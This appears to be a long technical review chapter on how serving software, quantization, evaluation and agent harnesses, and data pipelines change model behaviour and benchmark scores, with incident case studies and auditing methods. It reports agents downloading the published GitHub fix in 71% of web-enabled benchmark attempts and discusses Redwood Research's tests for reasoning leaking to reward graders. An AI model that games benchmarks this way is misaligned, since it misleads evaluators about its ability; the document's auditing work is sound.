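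In Kaya's measurements, running the same weights twice in the same software gave identical text for all 100 test prompts in each of two models. Switching to an 8-bit copy, which predicts text almost exactly as well, left only 7% to 35% of replies unchanged. For 3% to 10% of prompts, the verdict on whether the model had complied also changed, though the overall rate of compliance did not shift clearly in any model. One changed reply at temperature zero is therefore poor evidence that an update made a model more or less safe.

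### When training and serving software disagree

Rounding also matters during reinforcement learning. Many projects use fast serving software to write the answers and separate training software to compute the gradients. The two hold the same weights but may use different precision or add numbers in a different order, so they assign slightly different probabilities to each token. The gradient formula in the section on loss functions assumes that the answers come from the model in training. If they come from a slightly different one, each token's contribution needs a correction:

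correction = probability in the training software / probability in the serving software

If the serving software gives a rare token a probability of 1% and the training software gives it 0.8%, the token appears 25% more often than the training software assumes. Its contribution to training should therefore shrink by a fifth. Small gaps can also add up over a long answer. If the two programs' probabilities differ by a relative 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 1,000-token answer differ by a factor of 2.7. If the direction is random, they typically differ by only about 3%.

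The main worry is therefore a systematic gap. Quantizing the serving copy to save time can create one, and so can sampling settings. If the serving software drops the least likely tokens before each choice, the remaining ones become more probable than the training software calculates.

GRPO's formula divides each token's new probability by its old one. If the serving software supplies the old probability, the ratio includes a correction for any mismatch between the serving and training software, and the mismatch shows up as ratios other than 1 before the first update. If the training software recomputes the old probability, every ratio starts at exactly 1, so the logs don't show the mismatch even though the answers still came from the serving software's distribution. A team can check for a mismatch by scoring the same answers in both programs. Comparing the token IDs can also reveal whether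 the two programs apply different chat templates.

### Anthropic's three serving bugs

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the company's serving systems, none of which changed the model's weights.

From August 5, Anthropic misrouted some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests until August 29, when a routine load-balancing change increased the share, which peaked at 16% on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

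On August 25, a faulty setting on Google-designed chips called TPUs began giving high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English replies.

The last bug came from a compiler option, on by default, that let some steps run in 32 bits for speed, although Claude computed token probabilities in 16 bits. Different parts of the program could then pick different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from consideration. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed tokens going missing at temperature zero and added a workaround. Its engineers removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed another fault, in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens. The search returned badly wrong results for certain batch sizes, so the same prompt could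 work on one attempt and fail on the next.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company switched to an exact search with more 32-bit arithmetic, accepting a small loss of speed, and now runs quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. In its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic denied ever deliberately degrading quality to cope with demand.

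Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026. According to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes made Claude worse in Claude Code and two related products, but didn't affect the API, through which developers reach the model directly. Tests run through the API would therefore have missed the problem.

### Old instructions in Grok's prompt

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update the night before to code upstream of the bot had brought back "a set of deprecated instructions". The update was live for 16 hours. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, the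 instructions told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and that it should reflect a post's tone in its reply.

KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces a statement in which xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". That is probably true of what changed that night, but less so of the result, because the instructions didn't mention Hitler and a model that was harder to steer might not have responded to them with antisemitic posts. Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which is a complaint about the model. xAI deleted the old code and published the new system prompt on GitHub, but outsiders can't read the code that inserts it.

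## Evaluation harnesses: how test software changes the score

The evaluation harness controls how a model receives a benchmark's questions and how its replies are scored. Most teams download a harness and run it with its default settings, so those settings affect the scores they publish and the decisions they base on those scores.

### One question, four ways to mark it

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "Why does ice float on water?" with four answer options. The harness can list the options in their original order or shuffle them, label them with letters or digits, and add an instruction such as "Answer with the letter only". It then has to determine which option the model chose.

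One way is to let the model write a reply and search it for a label. The other, likelihood scoring, needs no reply. In its usual form, the software leaves out the list of options, adds the text of each option to the question in turn, and computes how probable the model finds that text:

log-likelihood = Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens)

Each extra token lowers this sum, which favors short answers, so many harnesses divide the sum by the answer's length. The numbers below are invented. Values closer to zero mean a more probable answer.

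| Option | Tokens | Log-likelihood | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. It is cold | 3 | **−6.0** | −2.0 | −0.60 |
| B. It is less dense than liquid water | 7 | −8.4 | −1.2 | **−0.25** |
| C. It is full of salt | 5 | −15.0 | −3.0 | −0.83 |
| D. That is just the way it is | 7 | −7.0 | **−1.0** | −0.27 |

Summing the log-probabilities picks A because it is short. Dividing by tokens picks D, a stock phrase whose words are easy to predict, and dividing by characters narrowly picks B, the correct answer. The same model is also marked correct if it sees all four options and writes "B". *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a further correction, which subtracts the log-probability each answer would have without the question. That would count against D, because it is a likely response to almost any question.

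Scoring written replies can also introduce errors. The harness in *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) lets the model write eight tokens, converts them to capitals and searches for a standalone A, B, C or D. A reply that begins "Ice floats because it is less dense" contains none of these, so it counts as wrong. A reply that begins "This is a question about density" contains the word "a", so it could be scored as option A.

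### The MMLU dispute of 2023

MMLU is a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In 2023, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard gave Meta's LLaMA models much lower MMLU scores than Meta had reported. The researcher Yao Fu ran the test independently and, according to Analytics India Magazine, found that LLaMA did better than its rival Falcon.

A user on the leaderboard's discussion page blamed a tokenization fault in the leaderboard's version of the harness (*Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*). The user said a later version would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average and give LLaMA-65B a score of 63.7. Because the fault affected one family of models, it also affected the ranking.

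Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* tested a set of models with three programs for running MMLU: the leaderboard's harness, Stanford's harness, and the code from MMLU's developers. Among other differences, the leaderboard's harness compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, while the other two used only the answer letters.

Standard code didn't end the problem, because developers could still choose their own prompts. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized companies for reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts, citing Google's Gemini announcement as an example. Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's benchmarks in June 2024, mainly because models had begun to match people on several of them and some models showed signs of having trained on the questions. It has since archived the leaderboard,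 which evaluated more than 11,000 models.

### Twenty-six configurations

Parupudi's study, from August 2026, repeats the comparison with newer models and on a larger scale. It tested 12 downloadable chat models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 3,679 questions from four benchmarks (ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA). The study is a small multiverse analysis with 26 configurations. Of these, 24 used written replies, with four prompts and six option orders for each, and the other two used likelihood scoring with two more prompts. The models always chose the most probable token, so only the harness varied.

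| Prompt and scoring | Configurations | Models in first place | Winning scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with periods, written reply | 6 | gemma4-31b | 87–89% |
| Letters in parentheses, written reply | 6 | gemma4-31b | 81–82% |
| Longer instruction with letters, written reply | 6 | gemma4-31b (4), qwen3-14b (2) | 74–75% |
| Digits, written reply | 6 | qwen3-14b | 60–63% |
| Options hidden, likelihood | 2 | llama3.3-70b (1), mixtral-8x7b (1) | 61% |

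Google's gemma4-31b scored from 31% to 89%. Four models came first under at least one configuration, including mixtral-8x7b, which was eleventh under the study's reference configuration (letters with periods, in the original order). Two of these wins are weak evidence, since llama3.3-70b won by one question and mixtral-8x7b by three. If TruthfulQA is excluded, mixtral-8x7b no longer comes first.

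Shuffling the options hardly changed gemma4-31b's total, which stayed between 87% and 89% with the first prompt. But the model got only 80% of the questions right in all six orders, so its results on a good many individual questions changed with the order. Smaller models can depend more on position. In TruthfulQA's original order, as the study set it up, the correct answer always came first. llama3.2-3b scored 19 points higher with that order than with one in which the correct answer came last.

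The 31% almost certainly comes from likelihood scoring. In the original order, gemma4-31b answered at least 41% of questions correctly with every prompt that used a written reply. Guessing would score 25%. Hiding the options makes some questions nearly meaningless (for example, "Which of the following is true?"). The software also scores a chat model by the probability of wording it might never use. Parupudi accepts that some readers will consider this method illegitimate for chat models.

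Without the two likelihood configurations, gemma4-31b ranks first in 16 of the remaining 24 and qwen3-14b in eight. Gemma4-31b's scores still span at least 36 points, because it scored no more than 52.5% in one of the digit configurations. So the harness still determines which model comes first.

It is less clear why digits lowered scores so much. The first prompt ends with "Answer with the letter only:" and the digit prompt with "Answer (1-4):", although Parupudi treats the two as differing only in their labels. Some models may have started an explanation and run out of tokens before they gave a digit. The reported scores don't separate wrong answers from unreadable ones, although the published data include a count that would.

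### How strict "robust" is

Parupudi calls a question robust for a model only if the result is the same under all 26 configurations. This is a very demanding test. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting a question right under each configuration would get it right under all 26 only 45% of the time.

A single bad configuration also limits how many questions can count as robustly correct. Because gemma4-31b scored 31% under one configuration, at most 31% of the questions can be robustly correct for it. At least 65% of the answers it got right under the reference configuration become wrong under that configuration alone. The likelihood prompts therefore account for much of the study's most quoted average, that 85% of correct answers become wrong under some other configuration.

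Fragile questions may account for most of the gap between neighboring models in the ranking simply because they make up most of the test, which weakens the claim in the paper's subtitle that they "manufacture" leaderboards. On average, questions that were not robust for both models carried 95.7% of the gap, but they also made up about 95.8% of the test, so they would carry roughly that share if every question contributed equally. Pooling the questions from all pairs raises the figure to 99.7%, somewhat more than an even spread would give. The tie between neighbors on the remaining questions is also unsurprising, since a question that gives the same result across 26 configurations is probably very easy or very hard for both models.

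### Agent harnesses: three conflicting findings

An agent harness gives a model its system prompt and tools, returns the results of the model's actions, and shortens the conversation when it gets too long. A score on a programming benchmark therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and estimates of how much each contributes differ between studies.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the harness often matters more than the choice among closely matched models. They report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, under the standardized SEAL harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. The six leading models spanned only 4.9 points under SEAL. These figures come from the vendor Morph, and Zhang and colleagues don't say how much a rerun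 would change them.

They also ran their own experiment, with three models and three harnesses on 100 tasks from the related SWE-bench Verified. Variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) added the missing comparison between swapping the harness and rerunning the same setup. Liu and Han ran seven models in three finished harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent) and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median case, as did swapping the harness. Swapping the model changed 26%.

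The largest of the three studies, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covers eight models and 54 benchmarks. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses.

### What could reconcile them

Much of the conflict arises because the studies compared different models and harnesses. Also, one of the ratios of 7.8 and 5.2 is based on variances and the other on ranges. The table makes the first two studies comparable by using average scores from Zhang and colleagues' grid.

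| Study | Models | Harnesses | Effect of model | Effect of harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3, closely matched | 3, built to run from minimal to full | 1.8 points | 10.0 points |
| Shi and colleagues | 8, from weak to strong | Terminus-2 and each company's own | 45.1 points | 8.7 points |
| Liu and Han | 7, of mixed strength | 3 finished products | 26% of outcomes | 13%, same as a rerun |

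The harness effects in the first two rows are similar in size, but the studies tested different ranges of models. Shi and colleagues included models ranging from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, while Zhang and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard. The harness can largely be ignored when choosing between a small model and a leading one, but not when ranking three leading models.

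Noise accounts for some of the rest. If an unchanged rerun flips 13% of outcomes, as in Liu and Han's hard tasks, three equally good models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would typically finish about 3 points apart. The actual gaps between models were 3.0, 2.5 and 5.0 points under the three harnesses, so the 7.8 may be a comparison of a real effect with something close to noise. The gaps of 8.5 to 13 points between harnesses were too large to dismiss as noise.

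Those harnesses also differed more than commercial products tend to. The weakest could not retry a failed action or recover from repeated mistakes. Every attempt had to end within 50 steps. Without such a tight limit, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps on hard tasks in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. A 50-step limit could make an efficient harness much more valuable, though neither study tested this.

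Averages also hide how a harness's effect depends on the model it runs. On a larger set of 445 tasks, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it didn't ask the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit. That ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven harnesses on office and software tasks and likewise found none that was best for all ten models. The gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for the tenth. Each combination was run only once.

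Some settings affect the score more than the choice of product does. When the agents were first allowed to use the web, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs. They also cite a study in which one harness solved 19.1% of tasks with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

It is still unclear how much of Claude Opus 4.5's 9.5-point gap came from Claude Code. A gap that size could be real, but the first check would be a second run under each harness. GPT-5.5 shows a similar gap on Shi and colleagues' set of 82 hard tasks, scoring 28.0% in OpenAI's Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, which is a difference of seven tasks from a single run of each.

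Scoring code can be wrong too. Shi and colleagues rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks that people reviewed because the tasks were broken. One SWE-bench Pro task checked for exact labels and log messages missing from the instructions, so a correct solution would fail. In all four tasks they reviewed from GAIA2, another benchmark, the adapted software never triggered the events the scoring code was waiting for, and every attempt timed out.

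### How scores choose the training data

Developers use benchmark scores both while building a model and after finishing it. To choose a dataset, they often train a small model on each candidate and keep the dataset whose model scores highest. The FineWeb team chose its deduplication method in much the same way.

Qian and colleagues tested how much the evaluation affects that choice. They scored six Norwegian 2-billion-parameter models, which differed only in their training data, in two ways. In the first, the prompt left out the answer options, and the researchers counted correct answers. In the second, the prompt listed the options with letters, and the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to the correct letter. The two setups also rescaled and averaged the results differently.

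The rankings largely reversed, with 12 of the 15 pairs of models changing places. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, went from first to last. Two models trained on text machine-translated from English rose from the bottom to the top. A scoring default could therefore determine whether a team trains its main model on translated English or on text that Norwegians wrote.

This pair of setups shows how bad the problem can get, not what happens on average. Qian and colleagues compared setups more generally by testing whether scores rose during training, were clearly different from guessing, and ranked models consistently. For small models, hiding the options usually did better on these tests, probably because such models haven't yet learned to answer with a letter. Recording the probability of the right answer did much better than counting correct answers. So each of the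 two Norwegian setups combined one good choice with one bad one. The researchers point out that passing these tests doesn't prove a setup selects better data.

The choice of measure also affects which checkpoint a team keeps. Suppose that over a week of training, the probability of the correct answer rises from 10% to 30% while a wrong answer stays at 35%. Accuracy on that question remains zero, so a team that looks only at accuracy might conclude that the training didn't help. With larger models, the difference between the two measures shrinks and accuracy becomes more useful.

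### Bias scores and unreadable replies

BBQ, a common test of social bias, describes a situation involving two people from different groups and asks a question about them. The model can choose the stereotyped answer, the opposite answer or "unknown". When the text doesn't contain the information needed, "unknown" is correct, and the bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown" − 1)

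Suppose a model answers 1,000 such questions with 900 "unknown", 80 stereotyped and 20 opposite answers. Its score is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, where 0 means no bias. Now suppose 300 of the "unknown" replies are careful explanations that the software can't match to an option. If the software drops them, accuracy falls to 600 out of 700 and the score rises to 0.086. If it counts them as wrong, the score is 0.24, four times the original for the same answers. A cautious model may be the most likely to write such explanations.

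Studies that report BBQ scores differ in how they determine which option a model chose. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) drops unreadable replies and warns that this can shift scores if some models produce more of them than others. *VoiceBBQ* (2025), which tests speech models, matches replies to options by their wording. *MASCRDM* (2026) scores each option by its likelihood divided by its length. This avoids unreadable replies but may not measure the same thing as scoring written or spoken replies.

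The score also depends on how much credit the formula gives for "unknown". *BiasFreeBench* (2025) converts the original score to a scale on which 1 is best and "unknown" earns half a point. On that scale, a model that correctly answers "unknown" every time scores 0.5, while one that always picks the opposite of the stereotype scores 1. The paper reports this version alongside its own score, which weights "unknown" differently.

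The closest measured example concerns bias in models used as judges. *AMEL* (2026) tested whether a conversation full of earlier "yes" or "no" verdicts changes a model's next verdict. Its software couldn't read 7.09% of the replies, mostly from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, and left them out. The measured effect was −0.17 standard deviations. It would have been −0.025, close to zero, if every unreadable reply had gone against the finding, and −0.32 if every one had supported it. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show that a small share of unreadable replies could determine whether the measured bias was negligible or noticeable.

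### Standards, ranges and disclosure

The simplest remedy is for everyone to use the same settings. *OLMES* (2024) is an open standard that specifies how to format multiple-choice questions, which worked examples to show, whether to score answer letters or answer texts, and how to adjust for length. Scores produced under it are directly comparable, and it takes little compute to run.

Scores still depend on the settings when everyone uses the same standard. If Parupudi's digit prompt were the standard, qwen3-14b would beat gemma4-31b every time, and nobody would see that using letters instead reverses the result. Qian and colleagues also object that OLMES chose its settings by convention and by highest accuracy, without testing which gave the most reliable signal. These objections are minor for a team tracking one model through training, which mainly needs each score to be comparable with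 the last.

Reporting a range of scores deals with the hidden reversal. Parupudi recommends publishing the lowest and highest scores, along with the share of questions that a model gets right under every configuration. Adding configurations can only lower that share and widen the range, so neither means much without a list of the configurations. As with fairness scores, a table of every result is more informative. Producing one costs 26 times as much as a single test, and using fewer questions to save money makes the ranking less stable. With 100 randomly chosen questions, the number of models that came first under at least one configuration rose from four to about five.

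Disclosing a harness's settings takes less work than standardizing them, and it matters most for agents, whose harnesses vary too much for any standard to cover. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that lists, among other things, the tools, the limits on steps, how the software shortens conversations, and when it retries. Readers can see from the card that two scores aren't comparable, but not which model would score higher under the same harness. To estimate that, Zhang and colleagues suggest testing at least two models under at least two harnesses. Liu and Han would also rerun the tests and use enough tasks to detect differences reliably. With 45 tasks, researchers would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, but with 445 they would detect even a 5-point difference four times out of five.

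A team that publicly claims one model beats another should test both with the same harness, repeat the run, and show whether the ranking holds after a few reasonable changes. It can also publish every prompt and reply, as Stanford CRFM did for MMLU. Anyone can then rescore the replies with different software, at almost no cost, and count how many the original software failed to parse.

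## Testing the infrastructure and repairing it

An auditor who doesn't have the resources to rerun a large pipeline can still test it in parts. In order of increasing effort, the auditor can read what passes between components, change an input that shouldn't affect the result, run two implementations on the same input, count what each step removes from each group, and retrain small models with one setting changed.

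### Reading samples at each boundary

A boundary is any point where one program passes data to another, such as between the filter and the tokenizer or between the model and the grader. At each boundary, the auditor saves records exactly as the second program receives them and reads a random sample. A log viewer isn't enough, because it may hide special tokens or show only the fields somebody expected to matter.

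If a share p of the records is faulty, and the reader recognizes every faulty one, the chance that n random samples contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of records that are faulty | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | about 30,000 |

The first and last rows match two of Anthropic's errors from the section on reward code, one of which exposed the model's reasoning to graders in about 8% of episodes and the other in less than 0.01%. A sample of 100 episodes would have had only a 0.02% chance of missing the more common error. For a rare fault that occurs at rate p, an auditor needs roughly 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 100 samples contain no faults, the auditor can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3%.

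People who read samples to look for faults have to know what counts as one. Redwood Research thinks reading 100 samples would probably have exposed the larger error, but only if somebody had told the reader that graders weren't supposed to receive the reasoning. If readers overlook half of the faulty records, the chance of 100 samples failing to expose a fault that affects 8% of records rises from 0.02% to 1.7%.

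Sampling from every source separately helps auditors find rare faults. Suppose a training run uses 1,000 tasks, and the code for one of them always passes the reasoning to the grader. If that task supplies 0.01% of the episodes, an auditor who samples episodes at random must read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding the fault. Reading one from each task requires only 1,000 episodes and is certain to include a faulty one. Redwood Research also suggests extra checks on the most influential parts of training, such as the end, where Anthropic's smaller error was concentrated.

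### Changing what shouldn't matter

In a counterfactual test, the auditor changes one input that should make no difference and checks whether the output changes. To test for exposed reasoning, Redwood Research proposes altering only the reasoning in a random set of episodes and seeing whether the reward moves by more than its usual noise. In practice, this could work as follows:

1. Pick 400 finished episodes at random and run each through the full reward code.
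2. Run the same episodes again unchanged, to measure how much the scores vary by themselves.
3. Insert an admission such as "I'm guessing here" into each episode's reasoning, leave everything else alone, and run them a third time.
4. Compare the change in step 3 with the variation in step 2.

Suppose the grader scores answers out of 10, and the difference between two scores for the same episode has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Over 400 episodes, the average difference has a standard error of 0.7/√400, or 0.035. If the altered episodes score 0.1 points lower on average, the drop is nearly three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. Detecting a drop of 0.01 points equally well would take 40,000 episodes. The edits should all push scores in the same direction, because mixed edits could raise some scores, lower others and leave the average unchanged.

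If the grader is a program that runs unit tests, its scores usually have no noise, so any change in the score is a warning. A simpler check is to put a made-up word in the reasoning and search the grader's input for it. This shows whether the reasoning reaches the grader, though not whether it affects the score, and it could miss code that passes the grader a summary of the reasoning.

An effect too small to measure this way can still matter over a long training run (see the section on reward code). To judge how much, Redwood Research suggests comparing the standard deviation of the reasoning's effect on the reward with that of the total reward. If the ratio is 1 to 10,000, then 100 million episodes would change the reasoning about as much as 10,000 episodes in which the reasoning alone determined the reward. This assumes the effect grows in proportion to the pressure. The reviewer knows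 of no strong evidence against that assumption but expects the leading companies to know much more about it.

The same method works on the model's own code. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a library that replaces the first example in a batch with a copy of the second and checks that the outputs for all the other examples stay the same. The outputs changed for GCViT, an image classifier in the popular timm library, so its prediction for one picture depended on which other pictures were in the batch. A similar fault in a lending model would make one applicant's result depend on who else had applied at the same time.

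### Comparing two implementations

Differential testing means running the same input through two programs that should give the same result, then investigating any difference. It is useful because the correct output of a pipeline is rarely known in advance. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that there is no universal standard of correctness for detecting silent bugs, which cause no crash or error message, so each test needs its own.

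*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of newly released models. It compares each part of a training run with a trusted reference, such as the model publisher's own files and code. In September and October 2026, it found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent. Comparisons with a reference were the first to detect 29 of the silent problems, while checks of whole training runs were the first to detect only one. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed the whole-run checks.

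The software that loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of some weight matrices. The matrices were square, so the swap didn't change their dimensions. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell as it would in normal training. In training code for another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the loss calculation left out the token that ends a reply, so the model got no training in when to stop.

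A third problem came from storing weights in a 16-bit format to save memory. For weights near 0.02, this format can only represent values about 0.00012 apart. The learning rate was 0.000005, so a typical update was too small to change the stored weight. In one step, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same, while the loss looked normal.

Two correct programs can still differ slightly because of rounding, so the test needs a tolerance. For each part of the model, Wen and colleagues compute

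s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where g is the gradient from the training code and g_ref is the gradient from the reference. They measure the same quantity between two identical runs and between 16-bit and 32-bit versions of the reference. The part fails if s is more than four times the larger of those two values. If identical runs differ by 1% and rounding alone causes a difference of 0.5%, the limit is 4%. When one framework split DeepSeek-V4-Flash across eight chips, some weights got eight times their proper gradient, so for those weights s would be 7, or 700%.

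In runs with no known defect, the error was at most 3.44 times the measured noise. Where a known defect caused a failure, the error was at least 4.35 times the noise. The margin is narrow, and the second figure includes only defects that caused the test to fail, so it doesn't show how many smaller ones went undetected.

The two programs also need to be independent, because programs that share a bug will give the same wrong result. Wen and colleagues cite work in which comparing ordinary processors with graphics chips missed 30 of 31 silent bugs. *TTrace* (2025) compares training on many chips with the same training on one, and found 14 silent bugs in the framework Megatron-LM, three of them new. This comparison is good for finding mistakes in how the work is divided among chips, but it would miss a mistake present in both versions. Plumbline couldn't check the layers of one of its five models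 because no independent implementation existed yet.

Even perfect agreement between implementations shows only that the software follows its specification. C4's blocklist would pass this test, because any correct implementation would remove the same medical pages.

### Counting what each step removes

To find harm from software that works as designed, an auditor has to count people or documents by group before and after each step. In an example from Schelter and Stoyanovich's IEEE Computer Society article, a hospital's script matches patients to their medical histories, drops the age column and keeps only patients from certain counties. Matching and filtering can both change the mix of ages, but nobody can see this in the data once the age column is gone.

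The mlinspect library solves this by attaching each patient's age group to the row as a hidden label. It works out the sequence of operations from the script and carries the labels through all of them. It can also flag surnames that are missing from a downloaded set of word embeddings. Rare non-Western names are the most likely to be missing, so deleting those rows could disproportionately remove people from some ethnic groups.

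In one trial of mlinspect, six experienced users who had just seen a demonstration all found the faults planted in two practice pipelines within half an hour. This suggests that the library is easy to use, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because the users knew there was something to find. The library needs group labels. It covers tables processed with pandas and scikit-learn, so developers who filter web text have to write their own counters.

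A separate alarm for each step can miss a loss that builds up over several steps. Suppose the alarm goes off when a step lowers a group's share of the data by more than 5%. Five steps that each lower it by 4% would leave about 82% of the original share (0.96⁵) without setting off the alarm. The auditor should also compare the final data with the original.

Deequ, another library that Schelter and Stoyanovich describe, tests new data after a model goes into use. Its users specify what the data should look like, for example that nobody's age group is missing and that the share of women stays near its usual level. If the data don't match, the pipeline stops and an engineer investigates.

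### Retraining small models

To measure how a setting affects a trained model, which these tests don't do, the team has to train at least two models that differ only in that setting and compare their results by group. These models are usually much smaller than the real one.

The main difficulty is telling the setting's effect from ordinary variation between random seeds. If the results of identical runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of

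σ × √(2/n)

The small Turkish model from the first section averaged 10 failures in 50 trials across its three identical runs, with a standard deviation of about 7.5. If a new setting halved the average to 5 and the variation stayed the same, three runs of each version would give the difference a standard error of about 6, larger than the effect itself. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 would take about 18 runs of each version. Most teams will do better with a less variable measure, such as the probability of a refusal averaged over many prompts. They should also repeat the comparison at a second model size, since a result that changes between two small models is unlikely to hold for a large one.

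### What automated checks catch and miss

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces TrainCheck, a tool that checks a training run for broken rules. The paper's main example is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model that Hugging Face helped train on 384 chips in 2022. Each chip kept its own copy of certain small layers, and the copies should have stayed identical. A library bug clipped the gradients for those layers on the first chip only, so the copies diverged. The loss looked normal, and the developers took ten days to notice the divergence.

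TrainCheck learns its rules by recording working programs, such as official examples, and looking for relationships that always hold under certain conditions. It learned from a run on just two chips that the copies of those layers should match. When tested on a reproduction of the BLOOM bug, it raised an alert one step after the bug first took effect.

Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors, and it caught 18 within one training step. Methods that monitor the loss, accuracy and similar signals together caught two. One of the 18 was the data loader fault described earlier, in which workers share a random seed. Six of the 20 errors came from the study that had guided TrainCheck's design, so the other 14 are a fairer test, and TrainCheck caught 12 of them.

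TrainCheck missed two errors. One made training stop early because the program had miscalculated the number of steps, and the other corrupted the weights when the software saved them. TrainCheck doesn't track ordinary numbers like a step count, or variables inside the function that saves the model.

The tool's false positive rate on programs without known bugs was below 2% when it had learned from five or six similar programs. In one real investigation, it had learned from a single program of a different kind, and 48 of its 100 alarms were irrelevant. Monitoring usually slowed training by less than 2%.

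A high detection rate on planted bugs may not hold for the bugs a team actually has. Torchtest2 runs up to 18 quick checks on a single batch before training starts. On 191 held-out models, it detected 78% of the bugs that Gwardys had planted, compared with 48% for a tool that monitors training. But only three of the 28 real bugs that Gwardys examined from the programming forum Stack Overflow were of a kind such checks could catch, as were three of the 18 errors in TrainCheck's published collection. Most of the others were in the code around the model.

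Jiang and colleagues also say that TrainCheck is not meant to find poor hyperparameter choices. It may even treat a bad default as correct, because a value shared by all the official examples looks normal. A team that uses these tools to find bugs still needs results broken down by group to find a harmful setting.

### Changing, requiring, warning or removing

Once an audit finds a harmful default, the maintainers of the library have four main options.

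Maintainers can change the default. Everyone who upgrades then gets the fix without knowing about the problem, as when PyTorch began giving each data loader worker its own NumPy seed. But unedited scripts will start to give different results, as happened with TRL's defaults. This option suits settings where one value is nearly always better.

If the right value depends on the use, as with an approval cutoff or the method for filling in missing incomes, the library can raise an error until the user supplies one. But users in a hurry will copy the value from the first example in the documentation, which then becomes the default in practice.

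A warning keeps old code working and lets maintainers explain the problem. It has little effect if the program prints dozens of warnings or runs on a server whose logs nobody reads. Removal is the hardest to ignore but breaks the most code, so maintainers usually give a warning first.

### The Boston housing dataset

Scikit-learn used the last two options for the Boston housing prices dataset, which it had long supplied with a one-line function called load_boston. Researchers had originally assembled the data to study how air quality affects house prices. One of the columns was

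B = 1000 × (Bk − 0.63)²

where Bk is the share of a town's population that is Black. The formula reflected an assumption that racial self-segregation raised house prices. It also hides the underlying figures, because a town that is 53% Black and one that is 73% Black both get a value of 10.

According to Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset*, many machine learning papers used the dataset as a benchmark, and users raised its fairness problems with scikit-learn's developers in 2020. By October of that year, volunteers had removed it from the library's examples and tests. The maintainer Olivier Grisel then asked in a mailing list thread, *About the Boston housing prices dataset*, what to do with the function that loads it. The options were to deprecate the function (announce its future removal), hide it from the documentation, which Grisel thought was probably a bad idea, or keep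 it and teach users about the problem.

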